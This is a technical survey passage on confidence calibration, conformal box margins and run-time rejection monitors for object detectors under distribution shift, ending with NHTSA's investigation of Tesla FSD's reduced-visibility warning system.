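The table compares the methods on COCO. Each repair was fitted on separate COCO images, and the calibration errors use a confidence threshold of 0.3.

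| Method for Deformable DETR | D-ECE | LaECE | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 13.2 | 44.1 |
| TCD | 12.4 | 13.1 | 44.0 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 12.9 | 44.4 |
| Platt scaling, fitted for D-ECE | 0.9 | 16.3 | 44.1 |
| Platt scaling, fitted for LaECE | 11.0 | 11.5 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for D-ECE | 1.3 | 15.7 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for LaECE | 10.2 | 8.9 | 43.7 |

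Rescaling confidence after training clearly works better than adding a calibration loss during training, provided the rescaling is fitted to the measure used for evaluation. Rescaling fitted for D-ECE makes LaECE worse than no rescaling, because it matches confidence to precision, while LaECE's target is precision times IoU, which is lower. *Correctness Metric Matters* accepts the comparison and concludes that a training loss is worthwhile only if it improves something that no later rescaling can recover.

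### Confidence on corrupted and naturally shifted images

Corruption often changes calibration much less than it changes accuracy. Oksuz and colleagues tested a COCO-trained Faster R-CNN on 45,000 Objects365 images with COCO's classes, and on corrupted copies of them. Before recalibration, LaECE was 41.7 on the uncorrupted images and 43.9 on the corrupted ones. After they recalibrated the confidences with a straight line fitted on ordinary COCO images, the values were 17.2 and 18.1. In their driving test, LaECE fell from 9.5 to 7.2 under corruption, although a combined measure of misses, false detections and badly placed boxes rose from 73.1 to 83.0.

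Missed objects probably explain part of this stability, because they don't count toward LaECE but still lower accuracy. The test also lets a detector reject images at the highest severity, which removes some of the hardest cases.

Kuzucu and colleagues compared repairs and training losses under shift, using a version of LaECE that compares confidence with the mean IoU of all detections in a bin, counting a detection that matches no object as 0. Under this version, a box with an IoU of 0.48 should have a confidence of 0.48, whereas LaECE at the usual threshold counts the box as wrong. The table gives this error for Deformable DETR, with each repair fitted on unshifted images from the same source as the detector's training set.

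| Method | COCO | COCO-C | Objects365 | Cityscapes | Cityscapes-C | Foggy Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 20.3 | 21.4 | 18.5 |
| TCD | 13.0 | 14.6 | 16.3 | 16.8 | 23.2 | 24.4 |
| Cal-DETR | 11.6 | 13.8 | 18.8 | 21.3 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Platt scaling | 9.6 | 12.8 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| Isotonic regression | 7.7 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 10.0 |

Under corruption and simulated fog, the repairs remain better than both no repair and the two training losses. But they lose much of their benefit on Cityscapes-C, where the error after isotonic regression rises from 9.0 to 16.4. TCD and Cal-DETR do worse than the ordinary detector on both shifted versions of Cityscapes, although the *Cal-DETR* paper reported better calibration on Foggy Cityscapes. The measure favours the repairs because Kuzucu and colleagues fitted them to match IoU, while the training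 losses are mostly designed to reduce D-ECE.

On the Objects365 images, the repairs help little. With isotonic regression, the detector's error is 17.2, slightly above the 16.4 it has without repair. A second measure, the average gap between each detection's confidence and its IoU, still improves from 35.8 to 33.3. Kuzucu and colleagues regard this limited benefit as an expected drawback of fitting the repairs only on unshifted images.

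Oksuz and colleagues' results for four detectors suggest when recalibration still helps under natural shift. The detectors were trained and the recalibration was fitted on COCO. The table shows LaECE on the Objects365 images.

| Detector | Before repair | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 43.3 | 16.9 |
| Rank & Sort R-CNN | 32.0 | 17.2 |
| Deformable DETR | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| ATSS | 15.7 | 16.7 |

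All four detectors end up with an error of 16 or 17, whatever error they started with. A correction fitted on COCO removes the overconfidence that a detector shows regardless of the dataset, which is large for the two R-CNN designs, but not the error caused by the change of dataset. Differences in how annotators drew the boxes may account for part of the remaining error.

Calibration can also improve on a different dataset if its images are easier. In *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022) adapted DETR and Faster R-CNN to two groups of COCO classes and tested them on COCO and Open Images. One group is giraffes and elephants, and the other is ten classes found in traffic. Their calibration error covers the probabilities of all classes, including "background", and counts a missed object as a confident prediction of background.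 It squares the gaps before averaging, so its values are not comparable with D-ECE. The table shows both scores multiplied by 100.

| Classes | Detector | mAP, COCO / Open Images | Calibration error, COCO / Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | DETR | 70.1 / 71.8 | 5.3 / 4.6 |
| Animals | Faster R-CNN | 63.9 / 64.8 | 14.0 / 11.2 |
| Traffic | DETR | 48.8 / 38.1 | 5.9 / 9.9 |
| Traffic | Faster R-CNN | 47.3 / 38.7 | 8.5 / 15.0 |
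| Traffic | Faster R-CNN, before duplicate removal | 47.3 / 38.7 | 3.0 / 4.6 |

The animals in Open Images are about 50% larger than those in COCO, with fewer per image, and both accuracy and calibration are slightly better on them. On the shifted traffic images, accuracy falls and the calibration error rises by more than half. Huseljic and colleagues found no noticeable difference in the entropy of the class probabilities between these images and COCO's traffic images, so the shift did not show up in the detectors' confidences.

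Removing duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS) also affects calibration. In the animal tests, Faster R-CNN was underconfident about objects before NMS and overconfident after it. NMS keeps the highest of several imperfect confidence scores, which tends to be too high. Developers should therefore fit a calibration correction on the final detections that the system will use.

Huseljic and colleagues also improved DETR's calibration on the animal images by retraining its last layers with more weight on the background class. The best of 100 versions used a weight of 8.6 instead of the usual 0.1. In the 2022 paper, they tried this only on the two animal classes, but they report in the 2024 journal version that it was effective in case studies on two datasets.

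### Changed class frequencies and recalibration

A detector's confidences can become miscalibrated even when objects look the same. In the first section's example, precision for pedestrians fell from 0.90 in the city to 0.47 on country roads only because pedestrians were rarer there. A confidence of 0.9 would be calibrated in the city but far too high on country roads.

This kind of error has an exact correction. If the new site has a tenth as many pedestrians but the detector mistakes the same number of lamp posts for them, the odds that a detection is right fall by a factor of ten at every confidence. Subtracting $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ from the log-odds of each confidence corrects this, which is Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = -2.3$. A user who knows how common pedestrians are at the new site can calculate $b$ without labelling any images.

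That shortcut doesn't work for fog or darkness, because nobody knows in advance how far precision will drop. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection across different kinds of images, notes that fixes such as temperature scaling assume labelled images from the same distribution, and that recalibration without labels is difficult. It adds that calibration can get worse even when an adaptation method succeeds in making the new images' features resemble those of the old images. Many adaptation methods retrain the detector on its own confident detections, so an overconfident detector is trained on its own errors.

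A moderate number of labelled images from the new conditions can reveal a large calibration error. If 100 detections in fog fall into the bin around 0.8 and 55 are correct, the precision is 55% with a standard error of about 5 points, so the 25-point gap is far beyond chance. The developer can then fit a separate correction for fog. The system must also detect when there is fog, or it will apply that correction to clear images and make its detections in them underconfident.

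Training a detector for robustness does not guarantee good calibration. *Improving Single Domain-Generalized Object Detection* (2024) found that adding more varied versions of the training images improved accuracy on shifted images but worsened calibration on both ordinary and shifted ones. Adding a loss that aligned the detector's outputs across versions of the same image improved calibration under shift. A developer who trains on repainted or otherwise altered images should therefore measure calibration again.

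For 3D detectors, Beemelmanns and colleagues adapted both TCD and Cal-DETR and measured D-ECE at confidence thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60 in steps of 0.05. Reporting the whole range answers the objection that the choice of a single threshold can decide which method wins. In their tests of predicted spreads, described in the section on variance heads, a change of city did more damage than corruption. That fits the results for 2D confidences, where a repair still helped under corruption but not after a change of dataset.

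### Conformal margins for boxes

A developer can also turn a box's uncertainty into a margin that should contain the true edge in, say, 90% of cases. Conformal prediction does this using only errors observed on labelled images, with no assumption that they follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. The simplest version works on one edge at a time:

1. Run the detector on labelled calibration images that played no part in training, and match its boxes to the true ones.
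2. Record the size of the error for the chosen edge in each of the $n$ matched boxes, and sort these errors.
3. For a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, take the error at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ in the sorted list as the margin $q$.
4. In use, state that the true edge lies within $q$ pixels of the predicted one.

With 99 calibration errors and $\alpha = 0.1$, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If a new error comes from the same distribution as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the margin. Strictly, the argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the 100 errors arrive carries no information.

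The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration errors, a particular user's coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. With 999 errors, it typically differs by about 1 point.

Suppose the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The margin for 90% coverage is then $1.645 \times 5 = 8.2$ pixels. If shift doubles the standard deviation to 10 pixels and the margin stays the same, the margin is only 0.82 standard deviations wide and covers 59% of edges.

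Covering the whole box is harder because all four edges must lie within their margins. If the four edges' errors are independent, margins of 8.2 pixels cover all four in only $0.9^4 = 66\%$ of cases. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* describes the standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which limits each edge's failure rate to $\alpha/4$. The probability that at least one edge fails is then at most $\alpha$, whether or not the errors are independent. In the example, this raises the margin to 11.2 pixels.

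| Spread of errors in use | One edge, margin 8.2 | One edge, margin 11.2 | All four edges, margin 11.2, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels, as in calibration | 90% | 97.5% | 90% |
| 7.5 pixels | 73% | 86% | 56% |
| 10 pixels | 59% | 74% | 30% |

The Bonferroni correction makes margins larger than necessary when the errors of different edges tend to occur together. Other methods estimate this dependence and get tighter margins. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* warns that these methods may be more sensitive to shift, since shift can also change the dependence.

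For some purposes, only errors in one direction matter. *TriCCOT* (2026), a detector meant to run on board spacecraft, passes image regions to a second network for classification and must avoid cutting off part of the object. It uses conformal prediction to adjust each edge separately so that a chosen share of the true objects, such as 90%, lies entirely inside the adjusted box. The adjustments can differ in size and sign. If the detector usually puts the left edge too far out, the adjustment can move it inwards.

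### Fixed and scaled margins

A fixed margin is the same size for every box, although errors are much larger for a half-hidden pedestrian than for a clearly visible one. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that average coverage does not imply the same coverage for every subgroup. If 80% of the boxes are cars and the rest are pedestrians, a margin that covers 97% of car edges and only 62% of pedestrian edges still covers 90% overall. Separate margins for each class avoid this imbalance, but they need enough calibration boxes of every class and depend on the detector classifying each object correctly.

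When an object's class is uncertain, the method of Timans and others first determines a set of classes that should include the true one, then sets the box margins according to that set. If a figure might be a pedestrian or a cyclist, using the larger of the two classes' margins keeps the true box covered in either case.

Scaled margins use the spread $\sigma$ that the detector predicts. Calibration divides each error by its $\sigma$ and finds the quantile $q$ of these ratios. The margin for a new box is then $q\sigma$. This corrects any constant factor by which the predicted spreads are wrong. If they are all half as large as they should be, $q$ is twice as large.

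Scaling also offers some protection under shift, but only to the extent that the predicted spread grows with the error. If both double in fog, coverage stays at 90%. If the error doubles but the predicted spread grows by only half, the margin in the example rises to 12.3 pixels and covers 78% of edges, compared with 59% for a fixed margin. The results for variance heads suggest that this second case is common, since predicted spreads often grew under shift but not enough to match the error.

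### Keeping the guarantee under shift

The conformal guarantee does not extend to images unlike the calibration set. Recalibrating on labelled images from the new conditions restores the guarantee for those conditions. Methods designed to avoid the need for new labels come mainly from classification, where the output is a set of classes that should include the true one.

In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) recalibrate using the classifier's own guesses as labels for the new images. Where the classifier is uncertain, they sometimes replace its guess with a random label. On three datasets of small images, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the predicted sets of classes larger. Their mathematical guarantee weakens as the classifier's errors and the distance between old and new images grow. To work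 for detectors, the method would also need another source of information about position errors, because a box that serves as its own label has an error of zero.

A method by Gibbs and others adjusts the threshold for each new image and keeps its guarantee under any shift within a class that the user specifies in advance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that this requires precise knowledge of the expected shifts, and reports that the resulting sets were much larger than necessary. A developer who expects fog of varying density might be able to specify that class, but an unexpected sensor fault would fall outside it.

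### Margins and missed objects

A margin calibrated on matched boxes applies only to objects that the detector finds. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians, and its margins cover all four edges for 90% of those. Then 72 of the 100 pedestrians have a valid margin. If fog reduces the number found to 50 and the coverage to 60%, only 30 do. Reporting only the 60% coverage would leave out the 50 missed pedestrians, who make up most of the 70 failures.

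Calibration images can also limit the number of misses, through the choice of the confidence threshold. If $R(t)$ is the average share of objects missed per image at threshold $t$ on $n$ calibration images, the developer takes the highest $t$ for which

$$\frac{n\,R(t)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

With 199 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.1$, the observed share of misses may be at most 9.5%. The expected share on new images like the calibration set is then no more than 10%. This requires a threshold that meets the target, and none exists if the detector produces no candidate box for 15% of objects. Lowering the threshold also lets in more false detections.

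Fog can break this limit, just as it breaks the coverage of the margins, because it removes candidate boxes that existed in clear weather. Kuzucu and colleagues report results in a way that keeps such losses visible. They report that Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors on COCO, finds 77.3% of objects, that 89.9% of its detections are right and that its correct boxes have a mean IoU of 81.2%. After repair, its confidence differs from the IoU by 19.3 points on average. Repeating these four numbers for each condition, along with the coverage of any margins, would show whether shift has damaged the detections, their uncertainty estimates or both.

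## Deciding at run time when not to trust the detector

A system can use a detector's uncertainty estimates to drop a doubtful detection, widen the margin around a box, give another sensor more weight, or reject the whole image and fall back on a safe action such as slowing down. Each response requires something different from the detector.

### What each response needs

To drop a detection, the system needs a confidence and a threshold. If the confidence $p$ is calibrated, the threshold follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $C_F$ be the cost of acting on a false detection and $C_M$ the cost of ignoring a real object. Keeping the detection then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$, and dropping it has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$, so the system should keep it when

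$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M} .$$

If ignoring a pedestrian is 20 times as bad as braking for nothing, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. The common threshold of 0.5 treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

Widening the margin around a detected object requires an accurate estimate of the uncertainty in its position, and usually the object's distance as well. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an uncertainty of 20 pixels corresponds to 0.8 metres for a pedestrian 40 metres away, but only 0.2 metres for one 10 metres away.

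The weight given to each sensor also depends on the size of its predicted standard deviation. Suppose a camera places a pedestrian 2 metres to the right of a car's path with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and lidar places her at 3 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Weighting each position by $1/\sigma^2$ puts her at 2.2 metres. If fog raises the camera's typical error to 2 metres and its predicted standard deviation rises to match, the combined position moves towards the lidar's estimate, to 2.8 metres. If the predicted standard deviation stays at 0.5 metres, the camera keeps 80% of the weight. With independent errors, the combined position then has a typical error of $\sqrt{(0.8 \times 2)^2 + (0.2 \times 1)^2} = 1.6$ metres, compared with 1 metre for lidar alone.

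Rejecting an image requires one score for the whole image, a threshold and a safe action to take when the image is rejected. A program that sorts photographs can pass the image to a person. A car on a motorway needs an early warning because it has to keep moving while it hands over control or slows down.

### The self-aware detection test

Oksuz and colleagues built a test that includes this last response. For each image, the detector must do three things:

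1. accept or reject the image;
2. return its detections if it accepts;
3. give each detection a confidence that matches both its chance of being right and the fit of its box.

The test has everyday and driving versions. Its ordinary test images come from a different dataset than the training images, so they already include some natural shift.

| Images | Everyday version | Driving version | Correct decision |
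|---|---|---|---|
| Training | COCO | nuImages | – |
| 45,000 ordinary test images | Objects365 | BDD100K | accept |
| Corrupted copies, severities 1 and 3 | Objects365 | BDD100K | accept |
| Corrupted copies, severity 5 | Objects365 | BDD100K | either |
| 110,000 unknown-class images | Objects365, iNaturalist, SVHN | Objects365, iNaturalist, SVHN | reject |

iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals, and SVHN contains house numbers. Each corrupted copy has one of the fifteen standard corruptions, chosen at random. At severity 5, rejecting an image does not lower the detector's score, but if the detector accepts the image, its detections count towards the score.

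Ordinary detectors have no score for the whole image, so Oksuz and colleagues calculate one from the detections. They define the uncertainty of a detection as $1-p$ and compare several ways of combining these values. For the everyday version, the table gives the AUROC, which is the probability, in percent, that an unknown-class image has a higher uncertainty than an ordinary one. ATSS is a one-stage detector.

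| Image uncertainty | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all detections | 20.9 | 66.2 | 85.2 |
| Mean over all detections | 84.1 | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| Mean of the five most certain | 93.4 | 93.8 | 94.4 |
| Mean of the three most certain | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.7 |
| The most certain only | 93.8 | 92.6 | 93.3 |

Summing the detections' uncertainties fails for Faster R-CNN, probably because it returns more boxes on images with familiar objects, and every extra box adds uncertainty. The mean over all detections works better, but the detector can return up to 100 boxes for a handful of objects, and many of those boxes are noise. Oksuz and colleagues therefore average the uncertainties of only the three most certain detections. If their confidences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the image uncertainty is $(0.1+0.2+0.6)/3 = 0.3$.

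They also tried the predicted box spreads of two Faster R-CNN detectors with variance heads. The spreads gave an AUROC of 85 to 88, compared with 94 for the same detectors' confidences, so the probabilistic boxes offered no advantage over ordinary confidence for deciding whether to reject an image. One likely reason is that the variance head learns only from boxes matched to objects. The classifier also learns from candidate boxes that contain no object, perhaps a thousand times as many, and so learns to give unfamiliar regions a low confidence.

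The averages are also high in large part because some of the images are easy. Faster R-CNN reaches an AUROC of 99.8 on house numbers and 97.6 on plants and animals, but only 83.7 on the unknown-class images from Objects365, which look most like the ordinary images.

To choose the rejection threshold, Oksuz and colleagues needed images that the detector should reject, but their validation set had none. They made some by blacking out every labelled object in the validation images. They then chose the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, the harmonic mean of the share of ordinary images accepted and the share of object-free images rejected. (The paper uses the false positive rate in place of the second share, but more mistakes would then raise the score, so it must mean one minus that rate.) The harmonic mean rules out the trivial solution of accepting every image, which would score 0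 instead of the 0.5 that an ordinary average of 1 and 0 would give.

### The combined score and its results

For accuracy, the test uses the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP), which counts misses, false detections and badly placed boxes together:

$$\text{LRP} = \frac{N_{\text{FP}} + N_{\text{FN}} + \sum_{\text{TP}}\left(1 - \dfrac{\text{IoU}_i - \tau}{1-\tau}\right)}{N_{\text{FP}} + N_{\text{FN}} + N_{\text{TP}}} ,$$

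where $\tau$ is the IoU needed for a match. In the first section's street scene, a confidence threshold of 0.4 leaves two correct boxes with IoUs of 0.81 and 0.63, one false detection and one missed pedestrian. With $\tau = 0.5$, the correct boxes add 0.38 and 0.74, so LRP is $3.12/4 = 0.78$. Lowering the threshold to include the lamp post raises it to 0.82, whereas AP would not change.

One confidence threshold therefore gives the best LRP. On COCO this was about 0.3 for ATSS and 0.7 for Faster R-CNN, and at these thresholds both detectors returned about six boxes per image. Oksuz and colleagues set the threshold separately for each class and recalibrate the confidences of the remaining boxes with a linear function.

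The quality on ordinary images is the harmonic mean of $1-\text{LRP}$ and $1-\text{LaECE}$, where LaECE is the localisation-aware calibration error. The same formula gives the quality on corrupted images. The final score, detection awareness quality (DAQ), is the harmonic mean of balanced accuracy and the two qualities. All values in the table are percentages.

| Version | Detector | Balanced accuracy | Quality, ordinary images | Quality, corrupted images | DAQ |
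|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Faster R-CNN | 87.7 | 38.5 | 26.2 | 39.7 |
| Everyday | Rank & Sort R-CNN | 88.9 | 39.7 | 27.5 | 41.2 |
| Everyday | ATSS | 87.8 | 39.7 | 27.8 | 41.4 |
| Everyday | Deformable DETR | 88.9 | 41.7 | 29.6 | 43.5 |
| Driving | Faster R-CNN | 91.0 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 43.0 |
| Driving | ATSS | 85.8 | 43.5 | 30.8 | 44.7 |

Deformable DETR does best on everyday images and ATSS on driving images. Oksuz and colleagues consider even the best scores too low to deploy such detectors in safety-critical systems without extra care.

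The low scores come mostly from LRP. If Deformable DETR made every accept-or-reject decision correctly, its DAQ would rise only from 43.5 to 44.3, and with perfect calibration instead, it would rise to 44.8. A higher DAQ also doesn't always mean better decisions about which images to reject. On driving images, ATSS has a higher DAQ than Faster R-CNN but is five points worse at these decisions. Balanced accuracy measures them directly, so it is a more useful comparison for a developer who mainly wants a detector for its ability to reject images.

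Oksuz and colleagues also measured how much each addition helped Faster R-CNN. Recalibrating the confidences raised DAQ by 2.6 points. Choosing the rejection threshold with the blacked-out images raised DAQ by only 0.6 points, although it increased balanced accuracy from 83.2 to 87.7.

### Images without boxes

Balanced accuracy measures whether a detector rejects unknown-class images. It does not measure whether the detector rejects images on which it fails, and it is not computed on corrupted images. There is some evidence that image uncertainty would also help with corrupted images. For Faster R-CNN, uncertainty rose with the severity of the corruption, and AP was lower on images with higher uncertainty.

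But a score built from detections has trouble with missed objects. If snow hides every pedestrian and car, the detector may return no boxes, leaving no confidences to average. A developer could assign the highest uncertainty to every image without boxes, but that would include images of empty roads, where returning no boxes is correct.

The test avoids this ambiguity because every image that a detector should accept contains known objects, but cars often encounter empty roads. Choosing the threshold with blacked-out objects probably worsens the problem, since it sets the system to reject scenes in which the detector finds nothing.

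Partial misses are even harder to notice. Suppose a detector finds three nearby cars with confidences of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92 but misses a pedestrian in the fog behind them. The image uncertainty is 0.07, the same as if the pedestrian were not there. If the detector instead finds the only pedestrian on a country lane with a confidence of 0.9 and produces two stray boxes at 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.63, even though it has missed no one. A score based only on the three most certain detections is therefore a poor guide to the object most likely to be missed.

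Natural shift may not show up in the confidences either, as Huseljic and colleagues found for the traffic images from Open Images.

### Judging the image or its features

A monitor can avoid the problem of absent boxes by examining the image itself. The simplest kind measures brightness, contrast or sharpness and raises an alarm when the value falls outside a set range. This can catch a blocked lens or a failed exposure. It is less suited to predicting how many objects the detector misses, because the size of a change in the pixels is a poor guide to the drop in detection performance. Measures such as PSNR cannot be used at run time, since they need a clean copy of the same image.

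Another kind of monitor measures how far the backbone's features are from those of the training images. The adaptation method of Yoo and colleagues calculates this distance to decide when to update the detector, and a developer could also use it as an alarm. It needs no boxes and no labels from the new conditions. However, the comparison of COCO-O with COCO-C showed that a large distance need not mean a large loss of accuracy, so a monitor with a low threshold would reject many unusual images that the detector handles well.

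A developer can instead train a second network to predict the detector's failures. The developer runs the detector on labelled images, marks those with a missed object, and trains the second network to recognise them from the detector's features. The labelled images must be new to the detector, because it misses fewer objects on its own training images. They must also include the relevant kinds of shift, or the second network may be as unreliable under shift as the detector. The second network only has to learn that the detector often misses pedestrians in similar scenes, so it can flag an image even if the missed pedestrian's outline is gone from the features.

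The monitor's training target also matters. In the 2026 *ContextShift* experiments, Faster R-CNN's misses rose sharply, but a monitor trained to predict AP would have shown only a modest decline. Where misses are dangerous, the monitor should therefore be trained to predict missed objects.

Earlier frames and other sensors can also reveal some misses. If a detector has followed a pedestrian for ten frames and then loses her in the middle of the road, she is probably still there. A compact group of lidar points with no detection box around it suggests a miss too. Comparing frames cannot help with an object that the detector never found, and the lidar check fails if the weather also blocks the lidar.

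### Choosing a rejection threshold

Whatever score a monitor uses, someone has to choose the threshold for rejecting an image. The example below uses 1,000 images, 100 of them so badly shifted that the detector's output is useless. The figures are invented, but the trade-off is typical.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bad images caught | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Good images refused | 180 of 900 | 27 of 900 |
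| Share of rejected images that are bad | 33% | 69% |
| Share of accepted images that are bad | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Balanced accuracy is higher at the strict threshold, but it doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. If accepting a bad image does $C$ times as much harm as refusing a good one, the total harm is $10C + 180$ at the strict threshold and $40C + 27$ at the lenient one, so the strict threshold is better only if $C$ is above about 5. This is likely for a car that might hit someone, but perhaps not for a camera that counts shoppers.

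The choice also depends on how common bad images are. If only 10 of the 1,000 are bad, the strict threshold catches 9 of them but also rejects 198 good images, so 96% of its rejections are unnecessary. It is then the better choice only if $C$ is above 56. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.85 and 0.74 because it uses only the two rates. A threshold tuned on a test set with many shifted images can therefore be far too strict for ordinary use.

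At 30 frames per second, even the lenient threshold, which rejects 3% of good images, would raise nearly one false alarm per second if errors in successive frames were independent. A system can wait for several rejections in a row before it acts, but waiting for ten takes a third of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres. Waiting also helps less than it would if errors were independent, because neighbouring frames are alike and tend to produce the same error.

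### Tesla's software in reduced visibility

On October 17, 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation that concerns a monitor of this kind in Teslas already on the road. The investigation covers Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that drives the car under the driver's supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury.

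NHTSA first asked whether Tesla's FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. The investigation now focuses on the "degradation detection system", which is meant to recognise when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this system in mid-2021, when it began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, with six more incidents to examine, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA adds that Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar environments, and in each, FSD lost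 track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the system on June 28, 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

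In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the true and false positives and negatives of two versions of Tesla's "vision failsafe", and for the cut-off that triggers each version. These are the quantities in the threshold example above. The agency also asks how many training images showed fog, glare or dust, and how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, its recognition, the alert and the handover to the driver. Another request asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections.

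The inquiry also covers the alert itself. A correct decision to distrust the cameras is useless if the driver doesn't notice the warning, and according to the letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, noting that wipers may deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness. The investigation therefore covers a narrower range of conditions than detector tests of natural shift, which include ordinary rain and night.

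Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to September 23 in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, an article on an October 13 crash, described the investigation as still under way. In its 2026 documents, the agency raises concerns about the software but does not conclude that it has a defect.

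### What crash reports can show about a detector

The reports establish that some cars crashed in glare, fog or dust while FSD was engaged. Combined with Tesla's records, they also show that warnings came late or not at all. This is enough to identify a type of failure that needs investigation. To calculate a failure rate from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles, we would also need to know how far those vehicles drove in such conditions with FSD engaged. NHTSA has asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, but that would not show how many of those miles were driven in poor visibility.

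Crashes are also a poor measure of missed objects. If the detector misses a car and the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to report. If the detector finds the car but the software brakes too late, the crash may look the same from outside as one caused by a miss. NHTSA's own description leaves open whether the system never detected a vehicle or detected it and then lost track of it, which are different failures.

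It can be unclear even whether the software was on. In the October crash, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on a closed freeway in California. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not independently confirmed this, and they had not established that poor camera visibility played any part.

The set of reports may also be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA (2025) is examining whether Tesla still owes reports on earlier incidents and whether those it submitted contain all the required data. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, say that redactions in the federal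 records limit what the public can learn.

NHTSA has requested video and vehicle logs for every relevant crash, along with recreations of what the car's display would have shown. With the video and logs, an engineer could label the vehicle ahead in each frame and check when the software first detected it, with what confidence, and whether the visibility monitor reacted. The engineer would also need recordings of foggy drives that ended without a crash to estimate how often the detector fails in fog.
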